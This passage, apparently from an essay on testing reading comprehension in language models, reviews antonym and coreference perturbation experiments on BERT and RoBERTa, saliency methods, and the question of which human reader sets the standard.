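- It does both consistently when the inputs change in ways that would not trouble competent people.

To apply the definition, a tester has to say which information is relevant. Ray Choudhury and colleagues do this for questions that compare two things and for questions that depend on coreference. For example, a passage says that *Blind Shaft* is a 2003 film and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* a 1932 film, and the question is which came out earlier. The reader should take three steps:

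1. Interpret the question. "Came out" asks for release dates, and "earlier" asks for the smaller of the two.
2. Find the relevant information. The reader matches each title in the question to the same title in the passage and collects the dates, 2003 and 1932.
3. Compare the values. The smaller of 1932 and 2003 is 1932, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

The experiments focus on the last step. Replacing "earlier" with "later" should change the answer to *Blind Shaft*. For coreference, the researchers altered 100 passages by hand. In one original passage, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The altered version introduces his nephew, Mike Wazowski, and continues, "He had an aunt in Auschwitz", so the answer becomes "Wazowski".

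The next table gives F1 scores. The unseen antonyms are expressions that did not appear as comparison words in the training questions, such as "more junior" for "younger".

| Model | Comparison, original | Familiar antonym | Unseen antonym | Coreference, original | Coreference, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
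| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

RoBERTa-large appears to handle comparisons well when the antonyms are familiar, but its score drops to 77.2 when they are unseen. That drop is larger than it seems, because guessing between the two candidates would score about 50. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that even the larger models learned specific words and not the general idea of comparison. They also conclude that the models do not follow the expected steps at all on coreference questions. The models still did better on these questions than a crude shortcut would. The best simple program the researchers could write, which picks the sentence most like the question and then a name of the right type, scored 21.5, compared with 50.9 for BERT-small.

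The evidence from unseen antonyms has a flaw. The published list of replacements turns "first" into "less recently", and gives "less recently" as one of three replacements for "earlier". But a film that came out less recently came out earlier, so these changes keep the meaning instead of reversing it. If the researchers reversed the expected answers here too, a model that understood the new wording would be marked wrong. "Earlier" and "first" are among the most common comparison words in the training data, so the mistake could account for much of RoBERTa-large's 21.7-point drop. Some of the other replacements are odd English ("Which film came out thereafter?"), and "more junior" can refer to rank instead of age. The researchers give no human scores for the altered questions, although their definition requires changes that competent people can handle.

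### Two ways to measure what a model relies on

The second condition concerns the information a model uses, which its answers do not show directly. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore computed saliency scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. They used two methods:

- Occlusion replaces one word with a blank marker and measures how much the model's score for the start of its answer changes.
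- Integrated Gradients starts from an input of blank markers and moves towards the real input in small steps. At each step it calculates how sensitive the score is to each word, and it adds up the results.

For comparison questions, the relevant word is "earlier" or its equivalent. The researchers checked whether this word had a significantly higher score than the other words in the question, excluding verbs and the names being compared. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage of the questions where the model had also passed the antonym test.

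| Model | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 |

(The paper defines these figures as shares of the whole dataset. That cannot be right, because BERT-small's 86.3% is higher than its F1 of 45.3 on the altered questions, and a question counts only if the model answers both versions correctly.)

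BERT-small relies on the comparison word most reliably according to Integrated Gradients and least reliably according to occlusion. Random sets of words passed the same check in only 5% to 8% of cases, so neither method is producing pure noise. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may fail to capture how the models reason, or that BERT-small may depend heavily on comparison words, but in a harmful way. It got 87% of the questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right and only 28% of the others, as if it had learned what to do with these common words and applied it to the others too.

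Either way, the saliency scores cannot confirm that a model meets the second condition. The claim that RoBERTa-large compares dates for the right reasons therefore rests on the antonym test, a behavioural test. That test does not check the second step, because a model that remembered both films' release dates could answer "earlier" and "later" correctly without reading either date in the passage. To rule this out, the tester could swap the two dates in the passage, but would then need a rule for what a reader should do when a passage contradicts their memory.

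### Whether the altered text has to make sense

Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue for perturbations that people can interpret and that change the right answer, unlike previous tests that added incomprehensible text, deleted words from questions or shuffled passages. They reason that a model that ignored the word "earlier" could not answer both the original question and its opposite correctly, so success on both is evidence that the model used the word. An unchanged answer is not evidence of this, because a model that ignores the whole question will also keep its answer. Readable text also lets the tester work out the right answer, whereas people may disagree about what a shuffled question means.

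A defender of nonsensical inputs can reply that some tests don't need an interpretation. If random letters replace every word of a passage, no method of reading can recover what it said, so the tester needs to know only what information remains. Removing the questions can also reveal that a model answers without them, even if nobody has guessed that the dataset's longest options are usually correct. An antonym test can expose only a shortcut that somebody thought of. Nonsense is also easy to generate, while the coreference test needed 100 passages altered by hand. Finally, people send models garbled or incomplete text, and it matters whether the model detects the problem.

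These replies justify removing information, but they are a weaker defence of shuffling or deleting a few words, because a reader may still be able to work out the answer. They also don't address the main argument for antonyms, which is that low accuracy on nonsense shows only that a model needs something in the input. Testing whether it uses the right word in the right way requires an edit that changes the answer. However, an altered question can be readable and still be incorrect, as the "less recently" questions show.

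### Which reader sets the standard

All of these specifications need a competent reader as their standard, but readers differ. Dunietz and colleagues had five annotators try out the guidelines on 12 stories. The annotators generally agreed on what happened and in what order. They differed over which unstated events to include, how to divide a chain of causes into steps and sometimes which alternative was implied in a "why" question. The researchers suggest merging the records and weighting each fact by how many annotators mentioned it. A tester could use the same weights to decide how seriously to take a failure, since a fact that only one annotator in five recorded is a poor reason to fail a model.

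Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that people also often skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. Someone in a hurry might find Strauss's birthplace by looking for a place name near "born". It may seem unfair to call this a failure in a model if competent people do it too, but the definition asks what a competent speaker would find relevant, which is not always what the speaker uses. The definition therefore describes readers at their best, and the scores of hurried crowdworkers are not a suitable measure of that.

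A model might also use a sound method that no person would think of. Ray Choudhury and colleagues allow for this as long as the pattern is valid and people would accept it afterwards. Their example is a system that predicts patients' health from previously unknown drug interactions. Experts could accept such a pattern as a discovery, but they could not accept a chance correlation with the release dates of Marvel films. Applying this exception requires knowing which pattern the model used, and the two saliency methods gave conflicting results even for a single word.

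Finally, each definition covers only one skill. Ray Choudhury and colleagues cite a classification of reading skills into five broad groups and define two skills from one group. They note that a single question can require several skills. To answer "Who came second?" from the harbour passage, a reader has to understand that "ten minutes later" means ten minutes after Marta, add ten minutes to half past eight, and then compare four clock times. The film example covers only the comparison, between two dates stated in the passage.
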